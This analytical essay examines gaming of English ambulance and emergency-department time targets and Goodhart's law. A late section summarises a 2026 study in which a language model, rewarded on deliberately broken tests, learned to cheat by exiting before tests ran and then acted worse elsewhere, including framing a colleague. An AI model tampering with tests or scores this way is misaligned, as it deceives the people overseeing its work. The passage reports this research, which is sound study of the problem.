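Late clock starts were partly legal, because the official rule allowed time to take the caller's details. The Independent's *Concern over ambulance response times* reports a BBC finding that many trusts waited at least a minute and a half before starting the clock. The Department of Health's *Taking Healthcare to the Patient* (2005) promised a stricter rule, which took effect in April 2008 and started the clock as soon as a call connected. Services then had to respond about 90 seconds faster on average. England's eight-minute result fell from 77.1% to 74.3% that year, even though services also began answering calls much more quickly.

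The allegation that trusts concentrated ambulances in towns is harder to judge. Doing so can help a trust reach more patients within eight minutes, at the expense of rural patients. In 2009–10, only a quarter of the most rural health areas met the target, compared with almost two-thirds of the most urban, but longer distances could produce this difference without gaming. Staffordshire had moved its ambulances from fixed stations to posts near expected calls and had also recruited first responders. The share of its responses that took 19 minutes or more fell from over 5% in 1995 to between 1% and 2%, so moving ambulances does not have to harm remote patients.

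Sending several vehicles was far more common. In 2009–10, English services allocated more than one vehicle to 49% of incidents, ranging from 28% in the East Midlands to 62% in Great Western. They cancelled more than two million vehicles before arrival. Some duplication was sensible, since a paramedic in a car can arrive first but cannot take the patient to hospital. But services also sent vehicles before they had finished assessing the call, and Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, complained of "millions of unnecessary ambulance journeys". His auditors blamed the target and the 2008 clock rule, which closed off one way of improving the figures but gave services another reason to send vehicles they might not need.

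In *Treating the clock and not the patient*, Price (2006) interviewed 20 experienced paramedics about giving clot-dissolving drugs before patients reached hospital, and they repeatedly raised the eight-minute target. They said it was open to "fiddling" and thought it could conflict with giving these drugs promptly and getting patients to hospital quickly. They also said the methods used to meet it could harm patients and crews. Price chose the participants deliberately rather than at random, so the interviews help explain how the target caused harm but cannot establish how often. CHI heard a similar complaint, that staff who arrived in 8.01 minutes and saved the patient were counted as having failed.

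### How much the alterations added

Bevan and Hamblin argue that England's improvement was mostly real because the most dramatic alterations added at most 6% to a trust's performance, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Neither they nor Public Finance specifies whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. If they are percentage points, a trust reporting 75% would have a true result of 69% and would have started from 55%. If they are relative increases, its true result would be 70.8% and its starting point 62.5%. On either reading, the worst alterations would account for about a third of a gain that size.

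But the two figures probably describe different things. London's result rose by 35 points, so the 20-point figure cannot be the largest gain at a single trust. It may refer to England as a whole. If a third of trusts, of average size, each added two to six points, altered times would have raised the national result by about 0.7 to two points. This supports Bevan and Hamblin's conclusion about the national improvement. The number of trusts that met the target is less reliable, because six points could lift a trust from 69% to 75%.

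The estimate also leaves out every other practice in the table. The 2008 clock rule alone coincided with a fall of almost three points across England, which is more than altered times are likely to have added nationally. CHI published its estimate in September 2003, before 2004–05, the year when the most trusts met the target.

Bevan and Hamblin report no frequency test for Wales or Scotland, so their natural experiment compares performance between countries but not gaming. Welsh staff also had a target, and if their records had the same break at eight minutes, star ratings would be a less likely cause of the English alterations. The closest thing to a comparison group is in Turner and Nicholl's study, where records from one rural and one urban service in 1997 and 1998 had no break like Staffordshire's.

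English records of category B and C calls could provide another comparison, because star ratings never rewarded reaching those calls within eight minutes. A break at eight minutes in those records would suggest a general habit of editing or a quirk of the software. If the break appeared only in category A, it would be much stronger evidence that staff were responding to the ratings or the target. Bevan and Hamblin do not report this comparison either.

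## What the case shows about optimising a proxy, 2009–2026

The ambulance study is better evidence of cheating than of Goodhart's law. CHI and later auditors showed that staff had falsified part of the score, though Bevan and Hamblin argued that most of the improvement was real. In this case, Goodhart's law concerns the link between response time and survival. Bevan and Hamblin could not measure whether that link had weakened, because they had no figures on survival under the star ratings.

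Altered records alone would only slightly weaken the link between recorded response times and survival. Suppose a trust records 75 of every 100 category A calls as on time, but six of the 75 were really late. The difference in survival between patients recorded as on time and patients recorded as late then shrinks by six seventy-fifths, or 8%. The error in the expected benefit is larger. If the trust had started from 55 on-time calls in 100, its recorded gain would be 20 calls and its real gain 14, so a minister who trusted the records would overestimate the number of lives saved by more than 40%.

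As a check on reported response times, Bevan and Hamblin wanted the government to also measure whether ambulances carried defibrillators and how often patients in cardiac arrest had a return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC), meaning that their heartbeat was restored. If reported response times improved but ROSC rates did not, inspectors would have a reason to ask how the service had achieved its times. Without such data, Bevan and Hamblin's statement that gaming "undermined the promised benefits" of the target is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure the loss.

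### Four situations behind one reported figure

Bevan and Hood describe four situations that a government cannot tell apart if it sees only a report that a service has met its target. The table applies them to ambulances and adds the evidence that could distinguish them.

| What is really happening | Ambulance example | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The service does well at everything that matters | Enough crews are on duty at the busiest times | Good survival, and good results on work without a target |
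| Targeted work improves at the expense of other work | Category B and C patients wait longer | Response times for those patients |
| The service meets the target but defeats its purpose | A vehicle stops the clock but cannot give the patient the care needed | ROSC or survival rates |
| The service misses the target and hides it | Staff record late responses as on time | The frequency test, or an audit of records |

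One trust can be in several of these situations at once. Staffordshire had some false response times, but it had also made real improvements and would probably have met the target without the false times. Asking how much of a trust's reported gain each situation explains is therefore more useful than asking whether the trust gamed the target.

Bevan and Hood feared that gaming would spread, because managers who report honestly see others rewarded for better figures and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They compared this to Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. In the NHS studies they reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. They could not say how common gaming was overall, because nobody systematically audited the figures. They suspected that the government preferred not to look because it also benefited from good results.

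### Useless or harmful optimisation

Goodhart's law can mean that pushing a proxy further stops helping, or that it starts to do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law and use a simple model to work out when each occurs:

measure = goal + discrepancy

For ambulances, the measure is the recorded share of calls reached in time, the goal is lives saved, and the discrepancy is everything that raises the measure without saving anyone. Suppose someone keeps only the options that score above a high cut-off. An option that does little to save lives can still pass if its discrepancy is large enough. The result depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how common very large discrepancies are.

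If the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, an option that passes the cut-off will exceed it by the same amount on average, however large a discrepancy it needed to pass. Among the options that pass, the score is therefore unrelated to how much an option does for the goal. This is the weak form, in which further optimisation is useless. Extreme values are much more common in a power-law distribution, and an option that needed a larger discrepancy to pass tends to exceed the cut-off by more. The options with the highest scores then tend to do less for the goal, which is the strong form. With normally distributed discrepancies, the link between measure and goal also fades, but extremely slowly.

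Altering a recorded response time fits the weak form because it raises the score without helping the patient. Moving ambulances from the countryside to towns could fit the strong form if rural patients lost more than urban patients gained, but nobody has shown that they did. The ambulance target is also a poor test of the strong form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's harmful cases arise at the extremes of a measure, and English managers had little reason to pursue extreme scores because the star ratings gave no extra credit beyond 75%.

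In its main results, their model also assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and exists before anyone starts optimising. This leaves out what happened in ambulance services, where control room staff created discrepancies because there was a target, and could stop when the trust reached it.

### When bunching at a limit helped patients

A study of another English target shows why gaming does not prove that patients were worse off. From 2004, hospital emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target also paid a fine of about $300 for each patient it kept past four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

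Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving the department rose to a large spike just before four hours. The target applied to every hospital and no systematic records existed from before it, so the researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it. They estimated what would have happened without the target from the shape of the data:

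1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the intervals well away from the limit.
2. They extended the curve across the range from 180 to 400 minutes to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without a target.
3. They compared the curve with the real figures. For patients in this range, the target had cut the average wait by 19 minutes, or 8%. In the version published in 2023, Gruber and colleagues put the reduction at 21 minutes.

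Deaths were harder to analyse. Patients who wait longer are usually more seriously ill, so moving some of them to just before the limit changes the death rate there even if the target has no effect on anyone's health. To allow for this, Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate they would expect among patients leaving between three and four hours:

expected rate = ρ × rate for patients who would have left by then anyway + (1 − ρ) × rate for patients whom the target moved forward

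Here, ρ is the share of these patients who would have left in that hour without the target. The actual death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points below the expected rate, a 14% reduction. A year after the visit, the reduction was about 3%.

The target also distorted treatment. Doctors ordered more tests, and the chance of hospital admission rose by 4.6 percentage points. The researchers found no significant increase in hospital procedures or length of stay, which suggests that many of the extra patients were admitted to meet the time limit. Treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5%. The researchers nevertheless estimated a cost of $43,000 per year of life saved, near the upper end of what Britain usually considers good value.

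They think shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, deaths fell most where waits fell most, but varied little with the number of extra admissions. They acknowledge in their VoxEU summary that this part of the evidence is not causal.

The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the patients doctors moved forward were typical of those who would have waited more than four hours. If doctors chose healthier patients, the method would overstate the benefit. The researchers tested the assumption on age, sex and arrival by ambulance and found only a slight excess of women. However, these three characteristics together explain just 6% of the variation in deaths, so doctors could have selected patients by their condition without the test detecting it.

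The study could also miss harm outside the emergency department. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. If hospitals still did this in 2011–13, other people waited longer for an ambulance, and the study would not count the effect on them.

Hospitals may also have recorded false times. In 2004–05, they reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77% of patients said so. Gruber and colleagues doubt that false times explain the spike in their later data. Almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12 and could have avoided fines by changing a few more records. Admissions and costs also jumped at four hours, which would not have happened if staff had only changed the times.

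The ambulance records had a similar spike with a different cause. Doctors can hurry a decision when a patient has waited three hours and 50 minutes, so a spike at four hours can come from a real change in behaviour. An ambulance crew seven minutes into a journey can do much less to arrive sooner. A spike at a limit therefore shows that people responded to the target, but someone who knows the work has to find out how.

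### Uses and limits of the AI analogy

People who write about AI often cite Goodhart's law, but few seem to use the ambulance case. The clearest link is in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), where Thomas and Uminsky cite Bevan and Hood's paper at some length but take their examples from emergency departments and do not mention ambulance response times. They argue that most AI methods work by optimising a metric, and do it so efficiently that they worsen the familiar problems of targets.

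Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, because it is harder to game many at once, and combining them with people's own accounts. The star ratings suggest that using several metrics may not be enough, because a few of their roughly 50 targets and indicators largely decided the result. However, the ratings also reduced many metrics to one score, which Thomas and Uminsky advise against. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmstrom and Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevents serious distortion.

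*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) also mentions the four-hour target for English hospitals, though not as evidence. An AI model wrote the passage for a fictional magazine article, which the researchers used as training material. The passage wrongly dates the target to the late 1990s.

Jose and Stastny's experiment is more relevant than the article. It concerns specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies its literal objective without doing what its designers wanted. They trained a language model on 103 programming problems with tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct program would fail. They rewarded the model for passing and gave it hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end. It also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one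 in which it could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules. Models trained on a repaired version of the problems showed no such increase in bad behaviour.

Three of the ambulance practices have close counterparts in AI:

- **Altering response times** resembles tampering with the score, as when a program stops before the tests can fail it.
- **Reclassifying late calls** resembles exploiting a loose definition. Trusts had discretion over what counted as category A, and an AI system may find a reading of its instructions that is easier to satisfy.
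- **Moving ambulances towards towns** resembles neglecting whatever the objective leaves out. The recorded times are true, so checking the records more carefully would not help.

The analogy helps in choosing safeguards because each practice needs a different one. Secure records prevent tampering, but they don't help a rural patient whose ambulance has been moved to a town.

The case is weaker as an account of why gaming happens. Ambulance staff knew that the target was meant to save lives, and some complained to CHI that a saved patient could count as a failure. They could fear discovery, feel ashamed or worry about their careers, and in 2006 some reported their own trust. Training can produce gaming without any such motives, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, whether or not the model understands what its designers wanted. A developer therefore cannot assume that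 a model will hold back, or report a problem, for the reasons that some ambulance staff did.

The difference is smaller for organisations than for individuals. Managers with poor star ratings risked dismissal, so over time the ratings could influence who ran the service. Bevan and Hood feared a similar process, in which honest managers would learn to game the ratings, although these managers would understand what they were doing.

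Unlike health ministers, AI researchers can also repeat the experiment. Jose and Stastny trained the same model with and without the loophole, several times each. England introduced star ratings once, for every ambulance trust, and no one can rerun those years with secure records. Controlled experiments on AI are now stronger evidence that a flawed score causes gaming than the ambulance case is. The ambulance case adds evidence that the problem also arises in a public service whose staff mostly share the government's goal.

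### Wales adopts an outcome measure

Bevan and Hamblin wanted governments to publish outcomes as well as response times. Wales moved in that direction on 1 July 2025, after a committee of the Welsh parliament reviewed the country's eight-minute target. Jeremy Miles (2025), the Welsh health secretary, announced a new "purple" category for suspected cardiac and respiratory arrests. The main measure for these calls is the share of patients whose heartbeat is restored and continues until they reach hospital.

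Wales still uses response times. The government expects ambulances to take six to eight minutes on average to reach both purple calls and calls in a new red category, which covers patients at high risk of an arrest. These two categories replaced the old category of immediately life-threatening calls. Official figures use the median, and a median below eight minutes means that crews reach at least half of calls within eight minutes, so the old limit remains in a looser form. An outcome has replaced response time as the main measure only for purple calls, which make up little more than 2% of the total.

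The results so far show no clear trend. StatsWales' *Ambulance activity and performance measures, July 2025 onwards* gives a ROSC rate of 21.4% for the first month. The Welsh Government reported 23.7% for September, and its *NHS activity and performance summary* gives 20.4% for October. The rate was 21.4% in February 2026, according to the Caerphilly Observer, and 22.5% in March, according to Nation.Cymru. The median response time to purple calls was just over seven and a half minutes in both July and March.

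Chance could explain all of these changes in the ROSC rate. The service receives roughly 800 purple calls a month. Even if crews attempted resuscitation on every call, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by up to three percentage points in either direction. Crews attempt it less often, so the real margin is wider. StatsWales warns that genuine trends may take time to appear, and its series begins with the new system, so it has no earlier rate for comparison.

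ROSC is closer to the goal than response time, but it is still a proxy. About a fifth of patients whom Welsh crews try to resuscitate reach hospital with a heartbeat, while fewer than 5% of people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive, according to Tenby Today's *Changes to ambulance response to focus on saving more lives*. Services could also game the new rate, which covers only patients whom crews try to resuscitate, by not attempting resuscitation on those with the least chance. Publishing the numbers of attempts and survivors alongside the rate would make this easier to notice.

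### England returns to ranking

In September 2025, England revived the other half of the approach that Bevan and Hamblin favoured by resuming public league tables of its ambulance trusts, 20 years after the last star ratings. By July 2026, critics were warning that the tables would encourage gaming. Their concern is plausible given what happened under the star ratings, but it is a prediction and not evidence that any trust has altered its records.

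Recent performance is weak evidence of whether the tables work. AACE's *National Ambulance Data* (2026), from the association of ambulance chief executives, reports that performance in June 2026 compared well with earlier Junes, despite a heatwave. Services answered emergency calls in seven seconds on average, 36 seconds faster than in June 2022, when demand was similar. But that comparison starts more than three years before the new tables, so other changes could account for the improvement. The association also represents the managers whose trusts the government ranks.

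England can detect gaming better now than it could in 2002. *Ambulance Quality Indicators Clinical Outcomes for April 2026* gives rates of return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC) and 30-day survival after cardiac arrest for each of the country's 11 ambulance services, and England publishes these figures every month. Analysts can therefore compare response times with patient outcomes, as Bevan and Hamblin wanted. If a trust rises in the rankings because of faster response times, but its cardiac arrest patients do no better over a year or more, inspectors should examine its records. However, cardiac arrests are only a small part of an ambulance service's work, so good survival figures would not rule out longer waits for other patients.
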